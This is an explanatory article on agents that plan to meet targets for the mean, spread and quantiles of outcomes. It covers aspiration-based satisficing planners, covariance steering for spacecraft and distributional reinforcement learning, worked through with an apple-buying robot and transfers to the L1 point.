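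In the errand, the SD limit restricts how often the robot can take the bus, whereas with only a mean to meet it could take the bus every time. The two quantities are X and X², and three reference policies give the corners (0, 0) for staying at home, (3, 9) for walking and buying one pack, and (6, 36) for walking and buying two. The aspiration set is a short vertical line at a mean of 2.5, with mean squares from 7.5 to 8.5. Suppose the robot freely picks the bus. The points attainable by bus form a line from (2, 6) to (4, 24), and the aspiration set shrinks to the middle of that line, (3, 15). Staying at home and walking are the other candidates. If the robot takes the bus with probability p and makes up the rest of the mean by walking for one pack, the mean square is 7.5 + 6p, so p can't exceed 1/6. The robot therefore takes the bus with probability 1/6, walks with probability 2/3 and stays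 at home otherwise. If it reaches the market by bus, it tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two.

The resulting distribution is at the end of the acceptable segment where the SD is largest. In this errand, that is true whichever action the robot freely picks, because making that action as likely as possible raises the SD to its limit. A household that prefers less variation has to lower the SD limit.

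How quickly the aspiration set shrinks is also a choice. A larger set leaves more options for later, while a smaller one lets the agent give its freely chosen action a higher probability now. Dima and colleagues suggest reducing the set's volume by equal amounts until only a point remains at the end. An alternative in their supplement cuts off the parts of the set that do not fit, without shrinking the rest. This keeps the sets larger, but each cut can add new sides and corners, and they expect this method to take more computation.

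### Finding the reference policies

The reference policies must surround some point of the acceptable set, or the simplex may miss the set. To find them, the planner picks a feasible target point and a random direction, then works backwards from the end of the episode to build a policy whose means lie roughly in that direction from the target. It then averages the directions from the points found so far to the target and looks for the next policy in that average direction. The search stops when the target lies inside the convex hull of the points, and d + 1 of them become the corners of the simplex.

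Dima and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that the number of attempts this takes grows in proportion to d. If the points lay in uniformly random directions around the target, the expected number would be exactly 2d + 1, or nine for the four rows of the household's goal. They tested the search on random decision trees with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action, which gives about a million final states per tree. In 1,000 runs for each d from 1 to 8, the average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1.

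The trees are a favourable test in one respect, because the changes in each quantity were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, whereas in the household's goal X² and the shortage indicator are both functions of X. The scale of the quantities also matters because the search uses angles. X² is in the hundreds while a probability is at most 1, so a planner would probably have to rescale the rows before searching. The rest of the algorithm gives the same results in any units, except for some of the criteria for choosing actions.

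Before the trip, computation is proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. During the trip, the time for each decision is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is a simplex, the decision time also grows with the fourth power of d. Adding the running total to the state multiplies the number of combinations, so most of the extra computation for the SD and quantile clauses happens before the trip.

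### Criteria for the free choice

The guarantee holds whichever action the agent freely picks, so the agent can use that choice for other purposes. A robot with an imperfect model might prefer actions it expects to learn from. It might also stay close to a default policy, such as one learnt from people who do similar shopping. Dima and colleagues measure how far the agent's policy is from the default by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the actions the agent takes.

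Another of their criteria is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. The measure is the largest possible entropy of everything that happens from now on, where entropy is the average of −log p over the possible courses of events. Let H(s,a) be this potential after action a in state s. It has a simple recursion:

H(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) · (−log P(s′ | s,a) + H(s′))

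H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s,a))

At the market, the robot has two actions whose results are certain, so H is log 2. Walking there also has a potential of log 2, and staying at home has 0. Taking the bus has log 3, because a robot that chose at random at the market could make 0, 3 and 6 apples equally likely.

The paper advises against simply taking the action with the lowest score, because optimising a safety criterion can also have unintended consequences. It suggests choosing at random, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−βg), where g is the action's combined score and β sets how strongly the score affects the choice. If β is 1 and the disordering potential is the only criterion, the robot stays at home, walks or takes the bus with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Choosing at random is itself a modest precaution, since an action drawn at random from many adequate ones is unlikely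 to be special in a harmful way.

### When the conditions fail

Some goals have no solution. If the fruit van is the household's only source of apples, no policy with a mean of 26 has an SD below 5.3, so a limit of 3 can't be met. The linear programme detects this, and the household can then use it to find the smallest E[X²] possible with a mean of 26, and from that the lowest SD it would have to accept. The step-by-step algorithm can't begin in such cases, because it has to start from a feasible point in the aspiration set.

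The guarantee depends on a correct, finite model without cycles, as it does with a goal for a single mean. If the bus reached the market only half the time, the errand policy with one bus ride in six would bring 2.4 apples on average instead of 2.5, and its SD would stay just under 1.5. The 5 per cent clauses require good estimates of the probabilities of rare events, for which the household usually has the least data.

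Dima and colleagues also assume that every simplex has its full dimension, which they expect in environments with enough actions and consequences. The errand violates this assumption because the points attainable by bus form a line instead of a triangle. The weights for the corners are then not unique. Any fixed choice of weights still preserves the averages, which is why the calculation for the bus worked, but the published general algorithm does not cover this case. Goals with quantile clauses can easily make a simplex lose a dimension. For example, with only three possible outcomes, the means of X, X² and the indicator for 0 apples always lie on a plane.

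### The cost of computing a policy

Linear programmes are easy to solve for their size, but the size of this one depends on how many running totals are possible. If an episode has at most T steps and each step changes the total by a whole number between −K and K, there are at most 2KT + 1 totals for each state. A robot with 50 states, 20 steps and changes of up to 10 apples needs at most 50 × 401 = 20,050 combinations of state and total. If the same robot tracks money in cents and can spend up to 50 euros per step, it needs up to about ten million.

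Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that this growth is hard to avoid. Their proof uses an agent that stops with a total of 0 half the time and otherwise passes a row of stalls. At each stall, it must choose whether to gain or lose a given number of units. The total has zero variance only if the gains and losses always cancel, so the agent must divide the numbers into two groups with the same sum. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, it can gain 4 and 7 and lose 5 and 6. Deciding whether long lists of large numbers can be divided this way is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

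The difficulty comes from the size of the numbers. When the changes are whole numbers and the goal sets an exact mean and a cap on the variance, as the apple goal does, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a method whose running time grows polynomially with K. A shopper that counts apples can use this method. For policies that ignore the running total, the problem remains hard even when all the numbers are small.

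A goal that sets a minimum mean is harder to plan for than one that sets an exact mean, because its acceptable set is not convex. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no equally fast exact method for it. They divide the range of possible means into narrow strips, solve a linear programme for the smallest mean square in each, and get an answer that is close in both mean and variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described optimising mean and variance over a fixed number of steps as lacking an efficient approach, although the problem arises in investment and stock-keeping.

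Quantile clauses make planning similarly hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies whether a policy exists that keeps a total cost within stated limits with at least a given probability. The limits can combine several inequalities, as in a 95 per cent chance of 20 to 32 apples. For models without cycles, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Even checking whether a fixed policy meets the requirement is at least as hard as any NP problem. These results, too, concern large numbers written in compact notation. A planner that tracks every total up to the largest limit can solve the problem in time polynomial in that limit. For the shortage clause on its own, a robot would need to count only to 10 and could treat all larger totals as the same. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional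 Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies quantile conditions on several quantities at once.

Haase and Kiefer use the example of a bus to explain why planning for the average is not enough. Someone who must not be late may do better to walk, even if the bus is faster on average.

### Certified policies for a swarm

The same kind of goal can apply to a group. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, consider a swarm of robots on a grid. At least 90 per cent of the swarm must eventually be at the goal, and until then, no more than 10 per cent may be in certain narrow cells at any time. The distribution is the share of robots in each cell, and each condition is a linear inequality in those shares. The apple clauses have the same form once the state includes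 the running total.

Besides a policy, their method produces a certificate, which is a proof that the policy works. One part of the certificate is a set of safe distributions that the swarm stays in until it reaches the target. The other is a function that assigns each of these distributions a nonnegative number, which falls by at least 1 at every step. Since the number can't go below zero, the swarm must reach the target. The algorithm writes the policy and the certificate with unknown coefficients and passes the conditions they must meet to a solver. If there is a policy that depends only on a robot's current cell and has a certificate made of linear expressions, the algorithm finds such a policy and certificate, provided the certificate is allowed enough inequalities.

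No known algorithm can do this for all such problems. The swarm has no time limit, and even with a fixed policy, deciding whether the share in one state will ever be exactly one quarter is as hard as the Skolem problem. The Skolem problem is to decide whether some power of a given matrix has a zero in its top left corner, and after decades of research no one knows whether any algorithm can always do so. An apple trip avoids this difficulty because it has a last step, at which the linear programme can check every clause.

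In tests on an ordinary desktop computer, the program verified a given policy in all seven examples. It found a policy of its own in three out of five, the largest of which had 15 reachable cells, but the solver reached its ten-minute limit on grids with 32 and 88 reachable cells. Finding a policy is therefore much harder than checking one, even at sizes far below the apple robot's 20,050 combinations. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the certificates to conditions on the whole course of the process, such as that the share in one state must return to at least 24.9 per cent infinitely often.

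Limits on spread also make problems about crowds hard to solve. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, look for policies that keep a distribution concentrated by capping its entropy at every step after a warm-up period. They prove that computing even an approximate answer is NP-hard under randomised reductions. Entropy, like variance, is 0 when an outcome is certain and positive for a mixture of two different outcomes, so the distributions under the cap do not form a convex set. Fixing the mean turns a variance limit into a linear condition, but it does not help with entropy because the weight of each state, −log p, depends on the distribution itself.

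## Steering a spacecraft to a required mean and spread

The SatisfIA glossary illustrates "aspiration" with a spaceship. One week from now, its expected position should be the L1 Lagrange point, the total standard deviation of its position at most 100 km, and its velocity relative to L1 at most 1 km/h. L1 is a point between two large bodies, such as the Earth and the Moon, where a small craft can keep pace with both. The goal resembles the order for apples, but position varies continuously, so a planner can't list every possible outcome.

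Control engineers call such problems covariance steering. They simplify them by assuming that the craft's motion is linear and that the disturbances are Gaussian (follow the bell curve). If the craft's initial state is Gaussian too, it stays Gaussian. Qi and Oguri (2025), in *Convex Bound of Nonlinear Dynamical Errors for Covariance Steering*, explain that the mean and covariance then describe the distribution completely. The covariance is a matrix whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. For position and velocity in three dimensions, the planner tracks 6 means and 21 separate covariance entries.

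### A planned input and corrections

Let x(k) be the craft's state at step k, m(k) the mean of that state, u(k) the thrust and w(k) a random disturbance with mean 0. The craft moves according to

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

where A describes how it coasts and B how thrust changes its state. The policy has two parts:

u(k) = ū(k) − K(k)·(x(k) − m(k))

The planned input ū(k) is the same on every flight. The second term is feedback, a correction proportional to the craft's deviation from the mean, and the gain K(k) sets its strength. If P(k) is the covariance of the state and Q that of the disturbance, then

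m(k+1) = A·m(k) + B·ū(k)

P(k+1) = (A − B·K(k)) · P(k) · (A − B·K(k))ᵀ + Q

The feedback corrections average to zero, so they don't move the mean. The planned input shifts all possible flights equally, so it doesn't change the spread. Okamoto, Goldshtein and Tsiotras (2018) show in *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints* that a planner can therefore choose the optimal planned input and the optimal feedback separately, unless other constraints link them.

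### One correction

Consider a craft on course for L1 that makes a single correction along one axis. Without it, the arrival position would have an SD of 300 km, before any later disturbances. The craft measures its deviation d and fires its thruster to shift the arrival point by −K·d. Later disturbances then add an independent error with an SD of 60 km. The final variance is

Var = (1 − K)² · 300² + 60²

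For a final SD of 100 km, the first term must equal 100² − 60² = 80², so 1 − K = 80/300 and K is about 0.73.

| Final SD | Gain K | SD of the correction | Mean squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 km | 0 | 0 km | 0 km² |
| 100 km | 0.73 | 220 km | 48,400 km² |
| 70 km | 0.88 | 264 km | 69,700 km² |
| 60 km | 1 | 300 km | 90,000 km² |

A tighter spread takes more control effort, and each further kilometre of reduction takes more than the last. Reducing the final SD from 100 to 70 km adds 44 km to the typical correction, and reducing it from 70 to 60 km adds another 36 km. If we ignore gravity, a craft that fires its thruster five days before arrival needs a velocity change of about 0.5 m/s to shift its arrival point by 220 km.

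No gain brings the SD below 60 km, because the last disturbances come after the correction. Lowering it further would require reducing the disturbances themselves. A gain above 1 overcorrects and widens the spread again, so an SD limit of 100 km allows any gain from 0.73 to 1.27.

Engineers normally choose the policy that needs the least control effort within the limits, which tends to use all the permitted spread. In a seven-minute rendezvous in *Square Root-Factorized Covariance Steering* (2026), the craft had to reduce the SD of its position from 100 m to 10 m, and the optimised policy met the final covariance limit exactly. SatisfIA's agents would instead accept the whole range of gains and choose among them by other criteria.

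### Which distributions a craft can reach

Okamoto and colleagues trace the problem to Hotz and Skelton, who in the late 1980s looked for constant gains that make the covariance of a system running indefinitely settle at a prescribed value. A mission with an arrival date instead needs the right distribution at a particular time. *Optimal steering of a linear stochastic system to a final probability distribution* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2014) derives the least-energy control for this case when disturbances act through the same channels as the control.

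In a second part from the same year, Chen and colleagues removed the restriction on the disturbances. They proved that a controllable system can reach any Gaussian distribution in any given time. A system is controllable if, without noise, its inputs could take it from any state to any other. Fengjiao Liu and Panagiotis Tsiotras pointed out a gap in the proof. *Addendum to "Optimal Steering of a Linear Stochastic System"* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2026) repaired the gap and confirmed the theorem.

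The theorem is consistent with the 60 km floor because it allows control right up to arrival. A second correction halfway through the later disturbances would lower the floor to 60/√2, or about 42 km, and 36 evenly spaced corrections would lower it to 10 km. Later corrections have less time to take effect, so they need a larger velocity change for each kilometre.

A craft may reach a distribution that it can't hold. Suppose it tends to be moving forward when it is ahead of L1 and backward when it is behind. The spread in position is then growing, and thrust can't stop this immediately because it acts on velocity first. Chen and colleagues show that constant feedback can maintain only some Gaussian distributions.

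### The quantiles of a Gaussian

Every Gaussian quantity is a shifted and stretched copy of the standard normal variable Z, which has mean 0 and SD 1. If X = m + σZ, each quantile of X is the matching quantile of Z, stretched by σ and shifted by m:

q(α) = m + σ · z(α)

Since z(0.05) is −1.645, the 5 per cent quantile is the mean minus 1.645 SDs. If a craft's mean position is at L1 and its SD along the axis is 100 km, its 5 per cent quantile is 164 km short of L1. The mean and SD also determine the expected shortfall of the worst 5 per cent, which is 2.06 SDs below the mean, or 206 km short of L1.

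The mean and SD clauses therefore limit every quantile. If the household's apples followed a Gaussian distribution with mean 26 and SD 3, their 5 per cent quantile would be 21.1. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and SD, guarantees only that this quantile is at least 12.9.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint sets a maximum probability of leaving a safe region, so it is a quantile clause under another name. For a Gaussian position that may exceed a limit b with probability at most p, the condition is

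m + z(1 − p) · σ ≤ b

Suppose the craft may overshoot L1 by more than 200 km on at most 1 per cent of flights. Because z(0.99) is 2.326, a craft aimed exactly at L1 needs an SD of at most 86 km, which requires a gain of about 0.79. If the mean didn't have to be at L1, the craft could keep an SD of 100 km and aim 33 km short. The planner now has to choose the planned input and the feedback together, since either can reduce the risk.

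Some risk levels are infeasible. With a floor of 60 km, no gain can bring the probability of a 200 km overshoot below about 0.04 per cent while the mean stays at L1. The glossary's velocity limit has a similar problem because it states no probability. Gaussian disturbances have no largest value, so the craft can only keep its speed below 1 km/h with high probability.

The probability of breaking at least one of several limits is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each one. A planner can therefore keep the total risk within 1 per cent by allowing each of ten limits a risk of 0.1 per cent, though this raises the required margin from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Okamoto and colleagues fix each limit's share of the risk in advance, which keeps the problem convex.

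They believe theirs was the first method to combine covariance steering with chance constraints. In one test, a moving point had ten steps to get from position 0, with an average velocity of 8, to an average position of 6 and an average velocity of 0. The control effort, measured by squared inputs, was 23.90 when they steered only the mean. Adding a limit that halved the final variance of position raised it to 24.05. Also requiring that position plus velocity have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding 20 raised it to 24.16, about 1 per cent more than steering only the mean.

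### A transfer to an orbit around L1

In *Robust Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization under Uncertainties via Sequential Covariance Steering*, Kumagai and Oguri (2025) plan a 57.4-day flight from an elongated orbit near the Moon to a halo orbit around the Earth–Moon L1 point. Because the spacecraft's motion is nonlinear, they approximate it with a linear model around a reference course, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat both steps around the new course.

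| Quantity along each axis | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the initial estimation error | 50 km | 1 m/s |
| Largest SD allowed during the flight | 500 km | 3 m/s |
| Largest final SD | 20 km | 0.1 m/s |

The final limit corresponds to a total SD of about 35 km, well below the glossary's 100 km, if the total SD is the square root of the summed variances along the three axes. If the velocity errors were independent, Gaussian and as large as the limit allows, the craft would be within 1 km/h of its target velocity on about 95 per cent of flights. At each step, the probability that the thrust command exceeds the engine's maximum must be at most 1 per cent. Within these limits, the planner minimises an upper bound on the 99 per cent quantile of the total velocity change, a measure of fuel use.

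The calculation took ten minutes on a laptop, over 60 rounds. Kumagai and Oguri then simulated 200 flights. The craft made its largest corrections on departure, at the lunar flyby and on the final approach. Around the flyby, some thrust commands briefly exceeded the predicted 99 per cent bound, probably because the linear model is least accurate there. The limits on spread during the flight also keep the craft close enough to the reference course for the model to work. Without them, simulated craft could escape the Earth–Moon region, even when the optimisation had converged.

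Babapour and Taheri (2026), in *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design*, limit the spread of a spacecraft's final mass. Their 5,000 kg craft flies to Mars in 349 days and arrives with an average mass of 3,686 kg and an SD of 57.7 kg. The mass varies because corrections use different amounts of propellant on different flights. Limiting the SD to 40 kg lowered the average to 3,676 kg, so the average flight used 10 kg more propellant. If the final mass is Gaussian, however, its 5 per cent quantile rises from about 3,592 to 3,611 kg, so the flights that use the most propellant end with more left.

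### When the outcomes aren't Gaussian

The formula with 1.645 SDs can be very inaccurate for a skewed distribution. For the robot that waits for the fruit van, it gives a 5 per cent quantile of 17.3 apples, but the true value is 27.

A missed burn can do something similar to a spacecraft. Suppose the thruster in the one-correction example fails to fire on 5 per cent of flights. A gain of 0.85 still keeps the overall SD at 100 km, because the SD is about 75 km when the thruster works and 306 km when it doesn't. The mean and SD are the same as in the Gaussian case, but the tails aren't:

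| Quantile | Gaussian | With missed burns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −164 km | −135 km |
| 1% | −233 km | −262 km |
| 0.1% | −309 km | −628 km |

The missed burns improve the 5 per cent quantile but double the deviation at the 0.1 per cent quantile, so mission planners who checked only the mean, the SD and the 5 per cent quantile would overlook the danger.

Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors*, call missed thrust the most disruptive uncertainty in keeping a spacecraft in its orbit. They model working and failed thrusters as separate modes, with the craft switching between them at random, and assume that the other errors are bounded. Because of this bound, their policy can keep the craft within its path limits with probability one in the model, which would be impossible with unbounded Gaussian noise.

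Another remedy is to work with simulated outcomes. *Robust Sampling-Based Covariance Steering for Aerocapture Guidance* (2026) applies this to a craft that uses the atmosphere of Mars to slow down, and directly optimises the 99th percentile of the velocity change the craft needs. In 5,000 simulated flights, this percentile was 15 per cent lower than with an earlier covariance steering method, and the worst case was 6.5 per cent lower.

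### Minimising miss plus fuel

The usual single-number objective adds the expected squared miss to a multiple of the expected squared control effort. In the one-correction case, it is

J = E[miss²] + λ · E[correction²]

where λ is the weight on fuel. With the mean already at L1, J is smallest at K = 1/(1 + λ). A weight of 4/11 gives the same gain of 0.73 as the 100 km limit. Okamoto and colleagues cite earlier results that covariance steering without chance constraints is equivalent to minimising such an objective with particular weights.

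The two approaches come apart when conditions change and the weight stays the same:

| Change to the example | Fixed weight of 4/11 | Final SD of at most 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Initial SD rises to 600 km | K stays at 0.73, final SD 171 km | K rises to 0.87 |
| Later disturbances rise to 120 km | K stays at 0.73, final SD 144 km | No gain is sufficient |
| Initial SD falls to 80 km | K stays at 0.73, final SD 64 km | No correction needed |

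The weighted sum always produces a policy, even if that policy is too imprecise for the mission. Using the limit instead shows when the requirement is infeasible and saves fuel when the craft is already precise enough.

The weighted sum can also leave an average error in place. If the planned course is known to end 300 km from L1 and the same weight applies to the fuel for correcting the course, the policy that minimizes the sum removes only 220 km of the error. Engineers can avoid this by setting the mean separately and applying the weighted sum only to deviations from it.

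## Learning agents that are told which return to deliver

The planners in the apple and spacecraft cases start with a model of their environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has no model and learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, and standard training aims for the highest average return. This suits games where a higher score is always better, but is awkward for an order such as "collect three apples".

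In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe agents that receive the desired return as an input. They work out which goals about the return distribution such agents can pursue and test a neural network version on small grids and the video game Pong.

### One agent for several orders

The agent observes its running total as well as the state of the world, and whoever gives the order chooses the number at which the total starts. Each apple adds 1. If c is the starting total, G the number of apples the agent collects and abs(x) the distance of x from zero, the score for the episode is

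−abs(c + G)

An agent that starts at −3 gets the best score by collecting three apples. If it starts at −2, it should collect two, and if it starts at −1, one. The designers train the agent only once. With ordinary rewards, they would have to write a reward function that counts the apples and rewards the agent at the third, write another for each other number, and perhaps train a separate agent for each.

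To choose an action, the agent estimates the distribution of the return still to come after each action, adds its current total and calculates the average distance from zero. In the market errand, walking always reaches the market, the bus gets there two times in three, and apples come in packs of three. For an order of three apples, walking and buying one pack misses by 0, while taking the bus and buying one pack misses by 1 on average, so the robot walks.

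If the household orders 2.5 apples, the robot again walks for one pack, because walking misses the order by 0.5 apples every time and taking the bus misses it by about 1.17 on average. The robot therefore always brings three apples, while the earlier shopper, which aimed at a mean of 2.5, could bring three on some days and none on others.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce this behaviour if the agent sees its running total. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's score. Starting from −3, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for every further apple. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the policy with the highest average return also has the best average score.

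### Scores that can be optimised step by step

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of an episode. Distributional dynamic programming stores a whole return distribution for each combination of state and running total, and at each step selects the action or mixture of actions whose distribution scores best.

Many useful scores are expected utilities, which means they are the average of some function f of the final total:

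| Aim | f(x) |
|---|---|
| Highest mean | x |
| Smallest average distance from a target | −abs(x) |
| Smallest average shortfall below a target | min(x, 0) |
| Highest chance of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | −x² |

The total starts at minus the target, except in the first row, where the starting value makes no difference. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method can optimise any expected utility if episodes have a limited length and rewards count the same whenever they arrive.

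Many learning agents instead have no fixed last step and discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. For these agents, the guarantee covers only the first three rows, because it requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning that changing x by some amount changes f(x) by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The fourth function jumps at 0, which can lead an agent to put off a reward forever. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 or nothing at each step, and its goal is a total above 0. Taking nothing now and the reward later achieves the goal equally well, so waiting is always optimal, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. The team found no similar failure for the squared distance, which is also not Lipschitz but has no jump.

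### Indifference to mixtures

Step-by-step planning needs a score that is indifferent to mixtures. Suppose chance decides which of several situations the agent will face, and policy A scores at least as well as policy B in each. Then the mixture of A's distributions must also score at least as well as the mixture of B's. Expected utilities meet this condition because the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. With discounting, the ranking of distributions must also stay the same when every outcome is multiplied by the discount factor γ.

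The goal of matching a fair coin fails the condition that replacing one policy in a mixture with another that has the same score should make no difference. The target distribution is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and the score is minus the Wasserstein distance from it, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A policy that always yields 0 is at distance 1/2, because half of its probability has to move by 1, and a policy that always yields 1 is at distance 1/2 for the same reason. The two policies therefore have the same score, but a mixture of 0 with 0 is still at distance 1/2, while an equal mixture of 0 and 1 matches the coin exactly.

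A robot that plans backwards can miss its target as a result. Suppose the household wants an apple on half of all days, and each day the robot is equally likely to reach an empty stall or a stall with one apple. If it plans for the second stall alone, it may toss a coin to decide whether to take the apple, because that matches the target there. It will then bring home an apple on only one day in four. To meet the target, it should take the apple whenever there is one.

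Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for every score that is not indifferent to mixtures, there is an environment in which this kind of planning fails. The standard deviation is such a score, as the coin toss between 20 and 32 apples showed. A linear programme avoids the problem by computing all decisions together. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) instead defines a "lifted" MDP in which dynamic programming can handle goals about the distribution of accumulated reward.

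If a score is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz, meaning that a small Wasserstein distance between two distributions allows only a small difference in score, it must be an expected utility. For agents that discount and have no last step, the team's guarantee therefore covers only expected utilities. It is not known whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary. Indifference to mixtures is closely related to the independence axiom of decision theory, which philosophers dispute.

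### Never below zero

In episodes of limited length, a score that is 1 if the final total has no chance of being negative, and 0 otherwise, also works. A mixture has no chance of a negative total only if the same is true of every part, so this score is indifferent to mixtures.

The score is not an expected utility, however. If it were the expected value of a utility function f, then f(0) would be 1, f(−1) would be 0, and a coin toss between 0 and −1 would score 1/2, but it actually scores 0. The score is not Lipschitz either, because moving even a tiny probability below zero lowers it from 1 to 0. No reward function can turn this goal into ordinary reinforcement learning, even for an agent that observes its running total.

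The household's quantile clause fails the test because it is more tolerant. Suppose the robot finds a good market or a bad one equally often, and the household accepts a 5 per cent chance of a shortage. In the bad market, the chance is 10 per cent whatever the robot does. In the good market, it is 5 per cent under policy A and zero under policy B. Both policies pass in the good market and fail in the bad one, so a planner that judges each market separately rates them equally. Over all days, A has a 7.5 per cent chance of a shortage and fails, while B has a 5 per cent chance and passes.

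For a single clause of this kind, the robot can instead minimise the probability of a shortage, which is an expected utility. The household then checks whether that probability is low enough.

### Searching over the starting total

Expected shortfall, the average outcome in a fixed worst percentage of cases, such as the worst half, also fails the test. One option gives one apple for certain, and another gives none or three on a coin toss. In the worst half of cases, the first averages 1 apple and the second 0. Adding a half chance of getting three apples instead to each option changes these averages to 1 and 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

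A planner can still optimise expected shortfall by using a different formula for it:

ES(α) = max over t of ( t + (1/α) · E[min(X − t, 0)] )

The best threshold t is the α quantile. The fruit van leaves the robot with 0 apples on 4 per cent of days, 27 on 88 per cent and 28 on 8 per cent. With α = 0.05, the quantile is t = 27, and the formula gives 27 − 20 × 0.04 × 27 = 5.4, the same value as before. A threshold of 26 gives 5.2 and a threshold of 28 gives −12, so setting it one apple too high is much worse than setting it one apple too low.

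For a fixed t, the planner only has to maximise the average of min(X − t, 0), which is an expected utility with a starting total of −t. It finds the best policy for each starting total on a grid and then compares the results. If the robot can wait for the van or buy 26 apples from the grocer, the best choice is the grocer with a threshold of 26, which gives an expected shortfall of 26. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit this method to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced the running total for this purpose. The robot must keep the same threshold for the whole trip, because choosing a new one at each step would bring back the original problem.

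### Planning without the running total

The possibilities are much narrower for an agent that doesn't keep track of its total. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that dynamic programming over a fixed number of steps, without discounting, can then optimise only the ordinary mean and scores of the form

U(X) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λX)]

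Storing whole distributions does not extend this list. The exponential works because the robot can ignore the apples it already has. If it has n apples and will get Y more, then U(n + Y) = n + U(Y), so the n apples add the same amount to every option. The robot can't ignore them when it is judged by its distance from a target. If the target is three, one more apple moves the robot closer when it has two but further away when it has three.

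A negative λ makes the agent cautious. For a Gaussian outcome, U is the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, so λ determines how much spread changes U but doesn't limit the spread.

Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. A planner can calculate the variance and all higher moments exactly without keeping a running total. It can estimate quantiles and expected shortfall by approximating each distribution with N equally weighted points. Marthe and colleagues show that the error in expected shortfall grows at most with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The error also grew quadratically in their test on a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 points per distribution.

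### A squared-error target

An agent that minimises the squared distance from a target controls its mean and its spread with one number. Let m be the target and μ the mean of X. Then X − m is the sum of X − μ and μ − m. When one squares this sum and takes the average, the cross term disappears because X − μ averages zero:

E[(X − m)²] = Var(X) + (μ − m)²

The last term is the squared bias. The household could already use a limit on this average in place of its SD clause.

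However, the formula fixes the exchange rate between the two. Exactly 23 apples every week gives an error of 9, the same as a mean of 26 with an SD of 3. A household that wants the right average over a year would much prefer the second. In the market errand with a target of 2.5, suppose the robot walks for one pack with probability p and otherwise stays at home. Its mean is 3p, its variance is 9p(1 − p), and its mean squared error is

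9p(1 − p) + (3p − 2.5)² = 6.25 − 6p

The error is smallest, at 0.25, when p = 1, so the robot always brings three apples. Walking with probability 5/6 gives the correct mean but an error of 1.25.

The household might try to correct this by giving the squared bias a weight w:

Var(X) + w(μ − m)² = E[X²] + (w − 1)μ² − 2wmμ + wm²

With a weight of 10, the best p falls to about 0.87 and the mean to about 2.6. But unless w is 1, the formula contains μ², the square of an average, so it is not an expected utility and the guarantee for step-by-step planning does not apply. Separate clauses for the mean and the SD don't require a rate for trading one against the other, though they do require a planner that can handle several conditions at once.

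Squared distance also gives large misses more weight than absolute distance does. Missing by 10 apples once is as bad as missing by one apple ten times under absolute distance, but ten times as bad under squared distance. The DeepMind team used absolute distance in its tests of exact returns.

### Earlier agents with a target

The idea of telling a learning agent which return to deliver is older than this work. Decision Transformers, which date from 2021, are neural networks trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the return still to be delivered. Heitzig counts them among the ideas roughly related to SatisfIA's.

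Such a network imitates the actions that preceded the requested return in its data, including those that led to it only by luck. Suppose the recordings of the market errand contain as many walks as bus trips, and the robot always buys one pack when it reaches the market. Of the trips that brought three apples, 60 per cent were walks and 40 per cent were successful bus trips. When the household orders three apples, a network that reproduces these proportions will take the bus 40 per cent of the time and bring 2.6 apples on average. An agent that minimises the distance from three will always walk.

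Generalized Decision Transformers replace the return with other information about the future, such as a whole distribution of rewards or positions. This distribution describes how the values vary over the steps of one episode, whereas the apple clauses concern how the final result varies between possible episodes.

During an internship that preceded SatisfIA's planning work, Dumas tried to make an agent's average return equal a stated target (*Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, 2023). He modified Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action, and DQN, which does the same with a neural network.

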